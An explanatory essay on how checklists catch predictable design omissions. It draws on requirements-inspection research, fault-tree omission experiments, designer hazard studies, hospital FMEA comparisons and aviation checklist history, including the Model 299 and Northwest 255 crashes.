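# Checklists as a safeguard against predictable design omissions in complex engineering systems

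## What a design omission is and how a checklist can catch one

A design omission is something a safe design needs that its designers did not specify or build. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank between two marks. It reads a level sensor once a second, starts a pump when the water falls to the lower mark and stops the pump at the upper one. The written requirements give the marks, the reading interval and the pump speed. If the sensor fails while the pump is running, the controller keeps using the last reading, which was below the upper mark, so the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. The program has no bug, because the programmers built what the requirements described, but nobody specified what the controller should do when the readings stop.

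Engineers know that sensors often fail, and a design checklist is one way to apply that knowledge to a new design. It is a list of questions that reviewers ask about a requirement, a drawing or a program before anyone builds or releases the system. For the tank, one question would be enough: "What happens if this input stops?" Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, describes criteria for software that controls physical processes, which she and her colleagues drew partly from past accidents. One criterion covers this question by requiring a defined behaviour in every state for when no input arrives within a given time.

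Leveson also holds that accidents involving computers usually come from incomplete or otherwise flawed requirements rather than coding errors. O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, an extract from the textbook *Software Engineering*, describes how an Airbus's braking system failed at Warsaw Airport. The inquiry found that the braking software had done what its specification required. The specification had left out the rare situation that arose.

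### Omission and commission

A fault of omission is something missing from a document that should be there, whereas a fault of commission is something wrong in what the document states, such as an upper mark set higher than the rim of the tank or two clauses that give different marks. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, an experiment on how people review requirements, divided omissions into four kinds. Missing functionality is a behaviour that the system needs but the document leaves out, such as the response to a dead sensor. Missing performance is an absent figure for speed, capacity or accuracy, such as a limit on how long the pump may take to stop. Missing environment is absent information about the hardware, software and people the system will run among, such as the fact that the sensor and controller share a power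 supply. Missing interface is an absent description of how the system communicates with things outside it, such as the alarm that should reach the night operator.

In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) precisely define a missing rule for the specifications of 5G mobile networks. They treat each communicating device as a state machine. When a device in state s receives a message m, the specification should determine the next state. Δ(s, m) is the set of next states that the specification allows. If the set has exactly one member, the case is well specified. If it has two or more, the text permits incompatible readings, and the repair is to narrow the wording. If it is empty, there is a gap, which Dang and colleagues call a design omission, and someone has to write the missing rule. The tank fits this definition if silence from the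 sensor counts as an input, as it does in Leveson's criterion, because the set is empty for the state "pump running" and the input "no reading for ten seconds".

Omissions in a specification have consequences even when every sentence in it is correct. Dang and colleagues report a case in which a legal command to release network sessions contained one out-of-date session identifier. One implementation released a single session, while another cut the device's entire connection.

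Many gaps are harmless, though. Dang and colleagues set aside missing rules for states that the system can never reach, and cases where every reasonable reading leads to the same outcome. Leveson argues more broadly that a complete specification is probably unattainable, since the only truly complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. Engineers can instead aim for a specification complete enough to rule out the behaviour they want to avoid. This is why the definition of a design omission includes the words "a safe design needed". Leaving the colour of the pump housing open is not an omission in this sense, because safety does not depend on it.

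An omission can also cause harm when no part has broken. In *Assurance of System Safety*, Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) describe a mobile robot that kills someone even though all its components work, because it has no function for stopping early for moving obstacles. They distinguish random faults, which come from causes such as ageing and radiation, from systematic faults, which come from mistakes in development, and note in a footnote that people may disagree about whether a missing feature is a systematic fault. Either way, the usual defence against random faults does not help with a missing feature. A second, identical controller protects the tank if the first one burns out, but it lacks any rule that the first one lacks.

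### Why testing against the requirements does not reveal the gap

Building software safely requires knowing that the requirements are right and knowing that the software fulfils them, two tasks that the textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* distinguishes. Most testing serves the second task. Testers of the tank controller would lower the water to the bottom mark, raise it to the top one, time the readings, and record a pass for each requirement. They would not test for a dead sensor, because no requirement mentions one. The blog Eight to Late (2009) quotes the software engineer Robert Glass, who argues that error removal in software starts from the written requirements, so reviews, inspections and tests all miss a requirement that is absent from the specification.

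A tester who unplugged the sensor cable would find the problem immediately, but the idea to try it would come from experience with other machines, because nothing in the requirements suggests it.

Careful reading helps reviewers find omissions less than one might expect. *HiddenLens* (2026), a paper on hidden assumptions in software requirements, attributes this to the requirement looking complete and well written, which leads reviewers to overlook what it lacks. Unlike a contradiction, which a reader can find by comparing two sentences, an omission leaves no text to examine.

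*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this asymmetry in language models, not in engineers. The experimenters planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had models review them. The models detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as wrongly missing ones. After a correction for false alarms on faultless lists, the figures were 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions, the latter barely distinguishable from zero. How far this carries over to people reading engineering documents is an open question, but the paper's explanation does not depend on the reader being a machine: a reviewer can challenge an item that is there, but has to redo the author's work to find a missing one.

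What does help is something outside the document to compare it with. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a reviewing model that had only the design document found 62.4% of the decisions that the document had left out. With the transcript of the conversation behind the design as well, it found 94.8%. On defects that were visible in the document itself, the transcript made almost no difference: four more detections out of 423 opportunities. So the extra material did not make the model a better reader in general. It supplied the missing half of a comparison. (The 62.4% is worth noticing too. A fair share of omissions do show from the document alone.)

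A checklist is also an outside reference, but a cruder one than the transcript, because it records what went wrong in earlier designs rather than the decisions made about that particular design.

### Predictable omissions and new ones

That limits a checklist to known failure modes, meaning ways of failing that someone has already seen and recorded, in the same system or a similar one. If a record exists, the omission was predictable, and a reviewer could have asked about it. The dead sensor is the clearest example. It is also a single point of failure, a component or input whose loss is enough to cause the harmful event. If the designers add a second sensor but wire both to the same power supply, one blown fuse disables both. Engineers have long recorded this kind of failure too, and call it a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

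A new omission has no record of earlier cases. Suppose the tank's owner switches to a novel lining that absorbs the sensor's ultrasonic pulses after two years in chlorinated water, an effect nobody has seen before. No checklist could have included it. Once the tank has overflowed and an engineer has written up the cause, the problem is predictable for the next tank with that lining, provided its designers have access to the record.

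The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because it depends on how broadly one words the record. "Sensors sometimes give wrong readings" covers both the strange lining and the blown fuse, and wording that loose makes almost any accident look foreseeable afterwards. Such a general item also gives a reviewer little help. "What happens if both level sensors lose power together?" is more useful because it directs the reviewer to a specific wire on a specific drawing.

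### Checklists, hazard analyses and standards

*Effective Technical Reviews* (Ballentine and Farchi, 2024) defines a checklist as a list of items to keep track of or remember, like a shopping list. For program review, it narrows the definition to a list of documented errors that commonly recur. The best-known checklists are operating checklists, which people work through each time they use a system, such as the pilot's list before take-off, which dates from the 1930s. They protect against skipped steps. A daily item for the tank's operator, "confirm that the level reading changes", might catch a dead sensor, but no operating checklist can supply a shut-off that the designers never built.

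A checklist's effect is also easier to measure in a repeated procedure than in design work. Crews and surgical teams run the same list thousands of times, so a researcher can count errors before and after its introduction. A design team may apply its list to a given design only once, and may not learn what it missed until years later, if ever.

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, and it is not limited to failures that have happened before. It starts from an open question, which Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011), the Malaysian edition of an international standard on risk assessment techniques, words as "what can happen and why". Several established methods structure the search. The training provider OSHAcademy summarises a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) as a formally structured way to analyse possible deviations in design conditions.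 For the tank, an analyst might consider more flow than intended, less flow, or flow at the wrong time. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) traces the effect of each component's failure. In fault tree analysis, as IEC's *risk assessment standards* describe it, the analyst defines a top event, here the overflow, and works backwards to the events and conditions that could cause it. An analyst using any of these methods might find the dead sensor without having heard of a previous case.

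A standard is an agreed document about how to do something, and its use is often optional. Standards Malaysia, for example, notes that its standards are voluntary unless regulators make them mandatory. A binding standard or regulation obliges the designer to have an acceptable answer to the questions that a checklist only prompts a reviewer to ask.

In practice the categories overlap, and one American workplace rule contains nearly all of them. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* applies to employers who handle dangerous substances above set quantities. They must carry out a hazard analysis of each process, and the accepted methods include checklists, HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees. The analysis must also cover known failure modes by identifying previous incidents that could have been catastrophic. The rule requires written procedures for start-up, normal running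 and emergency shutdown. Before a new plant receives its chemicals, the employer must confirm that the construction matches the design specifications and that a hazard analysis has taken place. The overflowing tank would have passed the first check but might have failed the second. Some industries also use a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A completed checklist can be part of that evidence.

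### How much a checklist can catch

For a reviewer to catch an omission with a checklist, three things have to happen. The list must have an item for it, someone must really put that item to the design, and that person must then see the gap. This gives a simple account:

share caught = coverage × chance the item is really examined × chance the examiner sees the gap

Coverage is the share of the omissions actually present for which the list has an item. Suppose that it is 0.7, that reviewers really examine nine items in ten, and that a reviewer who examines the right item sees the gap half the time. The share caught is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.315, a little under a third. All these numbers are invented, and so are the others in this table:

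| Situation | Coverage | Examined | Seen | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| Two independent examiners | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | about 0.47 |
| Two examiners with similar blind spots | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 0.38 |
| One examiner, much longer list | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

A second examiner raises the chance of seeing the gap from 0.5 to 0.75, because the chance that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. This calculation assumes that the examiners' misses are independent. Two people who trained together and worked on the same earlier pumps will tend to miss the same things; in the third row, the second examiner finds only a fifth of what the first missed. More examiners cannot raise the result above 0.63, the product of coverage and examination, because they do not add items to the list or make anyone work through the items they skip.

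As the last row shows, a longer list covers more, but people stop reading it properly. Ballentine and Farchi suggest starting with about ten items and expect that nobody will use a list of a hundred. They call a document of 500 pitfalls clearly useless as a checklist, though it may serve for reference. They also advise teams to remove old items, which teams often fail to do. Their advice comes from industry experience, not a controlled comparison, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

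Coverage is hard to establish for a real design because nobody knows how many omissions it contains. Experimenters therefore use documents with known faults and measure the share that a reviewer or team finds, called the detection rate. This rate includes faults the reviewer would have found without a checklist, so the natural baseline is ad hoc review, in which each reader relies on experience, with no list or procedure. If an ad hoc reader would have found 0.2 of the omissions, all of them among the 0.315 found with the checklist, the checklist has added only 0.115. A stricter comparison is with scenario-based review, in which each reader follows a set procedure for finding one class of fault.

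Finding an omission also does not guarantee that it will be fixed. A reviewer can write "no response to sensor failure" in the margin, and the project can still ship the controller unchanged. To address this, the American chemical rule separately requires the employer to resolve the hazard team's recommendations, document how, and keep that record for the life of the process.

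## What designers and analysts leave out when they work from memory

A reviewer who reads the tank's requirements without a list can compare them only with what comes to mind. How much a checklist adds therefore depends on how much engineers leave out when they work from memory, and on whether they can tell that something is missing. To study whether people notice such omissions, psychologists used the example of a car that would not start.

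### A fault tree with branches removed

The classic experiment appeared in 1978 in *Fault Trees*, by the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, which Routledge reissued in 2012. They drew a chart that sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems".

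Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the procedure in *Facts vs. Fears*. One group of college students saw the whole tree. A second group saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and other-engine branches. Each student imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches shown. The experimenters told all three groups that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility and that the last branch was for the rest.

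Students who saw the full tree put 0.078 of the failures under "all other problems" and a total of 0.39 under starting, ignition and mischief. The second group's tree lacked those three branches. If these students had noticed the omission, they would have put the sum, 0.468, under "all other problems", six times the first group's figure. They put only about 0.16 there, double the first group's figure, so only about a fifth of the missing 0.39 went into that category. They spread the rest over the three branches still shown.

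The 0.468 comes from other students' guesses, not from garage records, so it doesn't measure how often cars actually fail. The experiment shows that two groups gave incompatible answers about the same cars because they had looked at different versions of the tree. In a second study, the psychologists got the same result and also found that people with a shortened tree thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely.

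The psychologists also gave the task to professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which is a little harsh. The mechanics raised "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have, compared with a fifth for the students. But they still overlooked about half of what was missing from a chart of their own trade.

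### Why the missing branches went unnoticed

The shortfall has at least three possible explanations, each with different consequences for anyone writing a checklist. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who never thinks of a worn starter motor cannot put it under any heading. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A student may think of damp ignition wiring but, finding no ignition branch, count it under "other engine problems". The third is credibility. A student may assume that whoever drew the chart listed the main causes, so anything unlisted must be rare.

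If credibility were the explanation, we would learn little about memory from the experiment. The students would have trusted the chart because it looked professional, which is often sensible, and telling them clearly that it was unreliable should fix the problem. If ambiguity were the explanation, the chart would need better headings. Only the availability explanation implies that people need to see the missing item itself.

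Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility on people's estimates. They varied how credible the cover story for the tree was. In separate tasks, they had people generate causes of a fault, to isolate availability, and sort causes into categories, to expose ambiguity. Biased availability was a broad threat to the estimates, and ambiguity added to the error where the person drawing the tree could not remove it. Participants had clear ideas of what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the shortfall to credibility.

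People mostly fail to allow for missing causes because those causes do not occur to them, and what does occur to them depends on their experience. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates's observation that people who live on flood plains tend to treat the floods they have recently experienced as the upper limit of what could happen. Likewise, an engineer whose last three pumps failed at the seals will presumably think of seal failure.

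This supports the use of checklists, because a specific item brings to mind a cause that the reader would otherwise pass over. It is also a warning, because the students with the shortened trees were working from a list too, and a reviewer whose checklist lacks an item on power supplies is in the same position. A final item reading "anything else?" is unlikely to help much, because the car chart had one, with an explicit warning attached, and people still underused it. Shortening a checklist can therefore lead reviewers to overlook the causes that were removed.

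Fischhoff's *Decision Making*, a chapter on designing and running a space station, applies the finding to engineering choices. He writes that people who draw up options often miss some that should be obvious and don't realize how much they have missed, so they think their analysis was more thorough than it was. He adds that judgment problems of this sort generally persist despite clearer instructions, higher stakes and more effort.

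Applying this result to design is still an inference. Dividing 100 breakdowns among headings means estimating how often each kind occurs, while a designer only needs to think of the possibility that a level sensor could fail.

### Designers looking at drawings

Building design offers more direct evidence because researchers can observe which hazards arise on site. In *Measuring and improving designer hazard recognition skill*, Hallowell and Hansen (2016) watched crews carry out 12 representative pieces of construction work and interviewed people to establish which hazards were present. They then gave 17 designers the design documents for the same work and asked them to find the hazards.

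About a quarter of the hazards on site could not be recognised from the documents. The average designer found 51% of the rest, or about 38% of all the hazards (0.75 × 0.51). Prompting designers with questions about the drawings could not raise that share above about 75%, because the remaining hazards arise only when the crew starts work.

Hallowell and Hansen then briefly taught the designers a mnemonic, which goes back to the injury researcher William Haddon, for the forms of energy that can hurt someone, such as gravity, motion and electricity. Recognition improved by 27% on average. If that is a proportional gain, the average rose from 51% to about 65% of the recognisable hazards. The result bears on how specific a checklist has to be. "Gravity" is about as general as an item can get, yet it prompted designers to check the drawings again for things that could fall, and they found more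 hazards.

Some of a gain like this may come simply from looking again. Hare, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Improving designers' knowledge of hazards*, used a control group, which helps separate this effect from that of the aid itself. They asked 40 architects and civil engineers, half of them novices and half experienced, to find hazards in fictitious computer-drawn plans. A randomly chosen half then used a digital tool that illustrated typical design-related hazards, while the others could use the internet.

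| Group | Mean hazards found before | Mean hazards found after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hazard tool | 11.7 | 16.95 | 5.25 |
| With the internet | 11.75 | 13.1 | 1.35 |

A second look with a search engine thus turned up about one extra hazard, and the tool turned up about four more than that. The difference was statistically significant. However, Hare and colleagues compiled a set of hazards that designers can influence and built both the tool and the test drawings from it, so the tool's coverage was unusually good. On a real building, with hazards that nobody had selected beforehand, the gain would probably be smaller.

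The designers most often named dangers of working at height, while most of the hazards they added after the prompting concerned health, such as the chemicals in paint and flooring materials. That fits the availability explanation, since a fall is easier to picture than a lung disease that develops over twenty years. Slovic and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people to estimate causes of death. People judged that accidents killed as many people as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many.

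Each profession also tended to notice the hazards of its own usual work. Architects noticed open edges, structural openings and things to trip over, while civil engineers noticed piling, temporary works and excavations. An architect checking a plan would therefore probably gain more from a civil engineer's help than from another architect's.

Both studies are about designers and design documents, so they are the closest evidence here on design omissions, though they do not measure them exactly. The hazards were to people who would construct, use or maintain a building, and recognising a hazard is only the first step towards specifying something to deal with it. The percentages also do not carry over to software, where experiments with planted faults provide separate detection rates.

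### Two teams analysing the same process

Even a formal method such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) relies on the team's memory. It makes the team chart the steps of a process and ask what could fail at each one, and why, but the members have to supply the possible failures themselves. They then score each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually on ten-point scales, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. They use this number to rank the failures, and recommend changes.

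Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested how well teams identify potential failures. In 2009, two multidisciplinary groups of staff at two large teaching hospitals in one English health service trust separately analysed the prescribing, giving and monitoring of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups agreed on the main steps. Each listed 50 potential failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

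The two lists together contained 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures, about a fifth of which appeared on both. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish in a lake. The first team found 17 of the second team's 50 failures, or 34%. If the teams searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, this suggests that the first team found about 34% of all failures. The total would then be 50 / 0.34, or about 147 failures, of which 64 would be on neither list.

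Neither assumption is quite right. Some failures are obvious to everybody, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of the total too low. But the hospitals may have had somewhat different practices, and two teams can describe the same failure differently, both of which would raise the estimate. The figure of 147 is an illustration, but it would have to be far too high for either list to have been nearly complete.

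Shebl and colleagues ran a second check that did not depend on these assumptions. They searched the database of incidents reported at the teams' own trust over the previous three years and found 22 that matched the scope of the analysis. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two involved prescriptions for the wrong route of administration and seven involved missed doses. Missed doses were the most commonly reported failure in the database, but neither team had listed them.

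Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and reports give a distorted picture of what goes wrong. In a digest of research on errors in health care, the medical writer Tim Albert describes a survey in which all 315 health professionals were reluctant to report adverse events to a superior. But under-reporting cannot explain why the teams overlooked something that colleagues had reported. Shebl and colleagues conclude that FMEA teams probably need sources of information beyond their own experience. A list of past incidents would have been one such source if the teams had consulted it, but engineers do not always consult their archives of recorded lessons.

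The scoring can also lead teams to overlook a failure. A failure with severity 3, probability 8 and detectability 8 scores 192, the same as one with severity 8, probability 3 and detectability 8. If the team raises the severity by one point in each case, the first score rises by 64 and the second by only 24. Shebl and colleagues object that the scales only show rank order, so multiplying the ratings has no sound meaning. The two teams' scores also differed markedly, so even a failure that both teams listed could rank near the top of one list and well down the other.

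This study is closer to design practice than a laboratory experiment is, but it did not examine design work itself. Engineers use FMEA on new designs, while these teams analysed an existing process that they took part in every week. That should have made the task easier, because they had seen the process go wrong. A team analysing a machine that nobody has built yet has no such memories of that machine.

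### Forgotten steps and steps that nobody planned

The psychologist James Reason studied omissions of a more everyday kind, in which people leave out a step of a familiar procedure. Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, argued that certain features of a step make people likely to skip it, so that one can pick out the vulnerable steps in advance. Albert's digest summarises the evidence. Reason asked 95 people to rate 15 possible omissions in photocopying. Leaving the last original in the machine came top, as he had predicted from its features. The copies have already come out, which makes the job look finished, and nothing in view points to the sheet under the lid. (These were ratings. Nobody stood by a photocopier and counted.)

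Reason also asked 147 undergraduates how they remember things they have to do, and they usually named sticky notes, diary entries and lists. Ten academic psychologists then judged how well such strategies met five criteria for a good reminder. In his conclusion, Reason stresses that reminders should be "timely and suitably located", which is why a note on the photocopier's lid is more useful than one in the manual. A later experiment in a train-yard simulator supports this. Twenty-eight undergraduates had to do a small extra task that reminded them of the final step, and they forgot that step 65% less often on average.

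In the book chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason distinguishes four stages at which an omission can arise. People may fail to see that an action is needed when they form the plan. They may see the need but forget the intention before it is time to act. They may leave the action out while carrying out the plan, often after an interruption, when they resume at a later step than the one they had reached. Or they may fail to notice the omission when they check their progress. Because omissions can arise at all these stages, Reason argues, they are likely to be the most frequent type of error, and he reports that they are.

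All four can happen to the engineer who specifies the tank controller. She may never think about a dead sensor. She may plan to add a response once the supplier confirms the sensor's fault signal, and then forget. She may be interrupted while writing the clause. Or she may read the finished document and not notice that the clause is missing. A reminder in Reason's sense suits the second and third cases, because she already knows what she wants to do. In the first case, the checklist item has to supply the idea and perhaps explain why it matters. "Sensor failure?" may be enough for someone who forgot, but someone who never considered it may need to read that the controller will go on acting on the last value it received.

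The evidence on reminders comes from operators who skip steps they know, so it supports operating checklists more strongly than design checklists. The advice on timing and place still seems to apply to design. An item about lost inputs will do more good beside the page where the engineer lists the inputs than in a binder that reviewers open a month after the design is fixed.

Reason's chapter also holds that errors take recurrent and predictable forms, and that some situations keep producing the same mistake in different people. This supports lists more generally, because a record of past omissions is a better guide to future ones if omissions recur than if they are random.

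### Whether experts need the prompt

Experienced engineers often object that they do not need to be asked about things they have known for decades, and the objection is worth considering. Students may overlook the ignition system only because they know little about cars. Experts have more cases to draw on and organise them better, and a list of elementary questions takes up attention that they could spend on the unusual features of a design.

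The data support part of this. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which compares experts with laymen on shortened fault trees, reports that people with more knowledge of the subject were more accurate and less biased. In Hallowell and Hansen's study, designers with field experience in construction scored 45% higher on average than those without. Among the designers whom Hare and colleagues tested, the novices gained most from the tool, and novices who had used it averaged 16.4 hazards against 15 for experienced designers who had not. (The exact size of the novices' lead is doubtful. The summary credits them with 105 extra hazards, 70 of them from tool users, which would leave 35 for the novices in the control group, although that whole group added only 27.)

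But experienced people still miss a great deal. In the fault-tree study, the more knowledgeable people, like the mechanics, failed to adjust fully for what was missing. Hallowell and Hansen's figures show roughly how much experienced designers missed. If the overall average was 51% and the experienced designers scored 1.45 times as high as the others, then their own average was at most 1.45 × 51%, or 74%, however the 17 were divided. Designers with field experience therefore overlooked at least about a quarter of the hazards they could have recognised. The hospital teams were also familiar with their subject, yet they left out the missed doses.

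Experts are also poor judges of whether they need help. Slovic and colleagues cite a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. The test concerned overconfidence in numerical estimates rather than omissions, but the result counts against relying on an expert's own sense that nothing has been left out.

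Fischhoff wished there were more studies of experts working in their own fields. The existing studies suggested that experts think like everyone else unless they have had the conditions for learning judgment as a skill, most importantly prompt and unambiguous feedback. Mechanics get some of this feedback when they see whether the car starts, but designers may wait years for it.

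## Operating checklists in cockpits and operating theatres

Pilots and surgical teams, unlike designers, usually learn within minutes or days whether things went well. Aviation has used operating checklists for longer, but surgery has better measurements of their effect.

### The crash of the Model 299

On 30 October 1935, Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio during a US Army Air Corps competition. It climbed far too steeply, stalled at about 300 feet, fell back onto the airfield and burned. The Army pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, who had been standing behind him, both died of their injuries.

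The best record of the cause is the summary of the official board's findings in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935). The board ruled out structural failure and engine trouble, and blamed locked control surfaces, chiefly the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that raises or lowers the nose. A pin in one of several holes held the elevator in place. The board concluded by elimination that the pin was in the first "up" hole, because the aircraft could not have taken off with it in a "down" hole and the pilot could not have got into his seat with it in the extreme "up" hole.

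In that position the lock made no noticeable difference during the takeoff run. After liftoff, at about 74 miles per hour, the elevator's effect grew with the square of the airspeed, so at 100 miles per hour it would have been about 1.8 times as strong as at liftoff. Pushing the control column forward moved small tabs on the locked elevator in a direction that raised the nose further. The board thought it improbable that any pilot would discover the lock in time.

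The board did not decide why the lock was on. The crew might not have tried to release it, might have pressed the handle only part of the way, or might have pressed it fully and had the mechanism fail, although nobody had evidence of an earlier failure. The co-pilot, Donald Putt, survived. In a recollection given by Samuel, in *30 Oct 1935*, he says that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls. (He also remembers moving the controls before take-off, which is hard to reconcile with a locked elevator.)

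Putt recalls that crews had until then locked control surfaces with pieces of wood that carried a red streamer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Fortress Went Down* (2004), the Model 299's builders had only recently installed internal locks to protect the surfaces from high winds. The new locks thus removed the streamer, and nothing in the design prevented a take-off with them engaged. By the definition used here, that was a design omission as well as a forgotten step.

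The Air Corps responded with checklists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) traces similar documents back to the 1910s, including a British squadron commander's 1918 notes on the Bristol Fighter, which listed what the pilot should check on the instruments. But pilots were expected to learn such material by heart, and the Royal Air Force still required this in 1937. After the crash, more pilots began keeping the list in the cockpit and reading from it.

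Crews then flew the first service B-17s for more than 9,200 hours without a major accident. That record is often credited to the checklist, but no comparable group of bombers flew without one, and every pilot of the type presumably knew about the lock after October 1935.

### How a cockpit checklist works

Half a century later, airlines everywhere used checklists, but almost nobody had studied them. At the hearing on a 1987 crash, Earl Wiener, a professor at the University of Miami, testified that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) partly filled this gap, and *Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993) gave a shorter account.

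Pilots can run a checklist in two ways. In the read-and-do method, one pilot reads an item, and then the same pilot or another carries it out. In the do-then-verify method, which most airlines used, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads each item aloud (the challenge), and another looks at the control and states its position (the response).

Working from memory and then checking against the list provides a backup that read-and-do lacks. In an invented example, pilots working from memory forget the flaps once in 100 flights, and the later check misses one forgotten setting in 100. The aircraft then reaches the runway wrongly set once in 10,000 flights. With read-and-do, a pilot who loses his place and resumes one line too low has neither set the item nor checked it. If that happens once in 100 flights, the aircraft is wrongly set once in 100 flights. As with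 two examiners of one design, the error rates can be multiplied only if the slips are independent, and a distraction that makes a pilot forget the flaps can also make him forget the list.

Degani and Wiener observed what 42 crews of one US airline did in practice, sitting in the spare cockpit seat on 72 flights totalling about 140 hours. They did not tell the crews exactly what they were studying and took no notes in flight. They were looking for kinds of behaviour and did not try to estimate how common each was.

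At night, some pilots took the checklist card out but left the light off, so they must have been reciting from memory. Others touched the card but left it in its slot. Some of the pilots who read the challenges kept their eyes on the card and never checked their colleague's answers. On busy approaches, the pilot flying often gave the correct response as soon as he heard the challenge, without checking the control. Several pairs called out and answered items in batches. When a list was long, crews tended to save time by setting up the aircraft as they read, which turned do-then-verify into read-and-do.

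Haste did not cause all of these errors. Degani and Wiener also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and many said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as correctly set, and answered accordingly. A pilot can therefore look at the control and still miss the error.

A pilot can more easily respond to a checklist item without looking if the response is just "set" or "checked". Degani and Wiener recommend that the response state the actual value, such as the altimeter reading, as one pilot had urged in a report to NASA's voluntary incident scheme. They also advise pilots to touch or point to each control.

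They found no simple rule for how long a checklist should be. Some older airliners had as many as 76 items to check before engine start, and many pilots complained of accidentally skipping items on long lists. Some people would list every setting, while others would list only those whose omission could cause an accident. Pilots disagree, for example, about the shoulder harness, which some consider critical and others fasten without thinking. Boeing's manual for the 757 left out anything that the aircraft's computer already monitored, but some airlines had their crews check those items anyway because computers fail too.

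The order of items matters because crews get interrupted. If each item carries a 2% chance of an interruption that ends the checklist for good, crews always reach the first item but reach the tenth only 0.98⁹, or about 83%, of the time. Degani and Wiener therefore put critical items first. In *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Turner and Huntley (1991) instead recommend putting items such as flaps and landing gear last before take-off or landing. Their order has merit because a setting that was right at the gate may be wrong after a change of runway. Degani and Wiener's solution is to list a very few items twice. Pilots call these "killer items", because omitting one can be enough to cause an accident.

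Some interruptions are the list designer's fault. At Denver, a crew reached the fuel item before the fuel truck had come, so they put it off. About ten minutes after take-off, they noticed that nobody had fuelled the aircraft and turned back. According to the incident report, fuel was not on board by the end of that list on roughly three-quarters of the airline's departures from Denver. A paper card cannot show which items are still open, so the crew had to rely on memory, which the card was meant to make unnecessary.

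In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines MD-82 stopped at 35,000 feet. The first officer, who was new to the aircraft, had been running the climb checklist alone, as the airline's procedure required. He had paused partway to wait for a command and then had to answer a radio call. He later thought he might have left the centre-tank fuel pumps off. The wing tanks had run dry while the centre tank still held plenty of fuel. The crew restarted the engines at 12,000 feet.

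### Three take-offs without flaps

Pilots extend flaps and slats, movable surfaces on the rear and front edges of a wing, to get enough lift at low speed. Taking off without extending them was a known failure mode by 1969, when the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash of a Pan American Boeing 707 after such a take-off. The NTSB asked for a review of airline checklists to make sure each reminded the crew of every critical item immediately before take-off.

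#### Northwest 255, Detroit, 1987

On 16 August 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-82 left the ground near the end of the runway at Detroit, rolled from side to side, hit a light pole and crashed. The accident killed 154 people on board and two on the ground; one passenger, a four-year-old, survived. The crew had extended neither flaps nor slats. With only the slats extended, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by 500 feet, according to the NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (2022).

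The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) reconstructs the omission from the cockpit voice recording. The first officer normally extended the flaps soon after the aircraft left the parking area, without having to tell the captain. On this evening, he was listening to new airport information at about that time, and then had to look up whether the aircraft was light enough for a shorter runway. The captain missed a turning. By the time they had dealt with this, they were past the point where crews usually finished the taxi checklist, and the NTSB believes they thought they had done it.

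"Flaps" was the first item on that list, where Degani and Wiener would later advise putting it, but nobody started the list. The captain was supposed to call for it, and the first officer was supposed to prompt him if he didn't. Instead, the first officer had been starting most lists on his own, and when he became distracted, neither pilot remembered this one.

Until eight months earlier, the flaps had also been on the before-take-off list. The airline had moved the flap setting to an earlier stage so that crews would handle the lever only once, kept the item on both lists for a transition period, and then deleted the second entry with the FAA's approval. The crew went through most of the before-take-off list that evening, so a flap item there would have given them another chance to check the flaps, though there is no way to know whether they would have used it.

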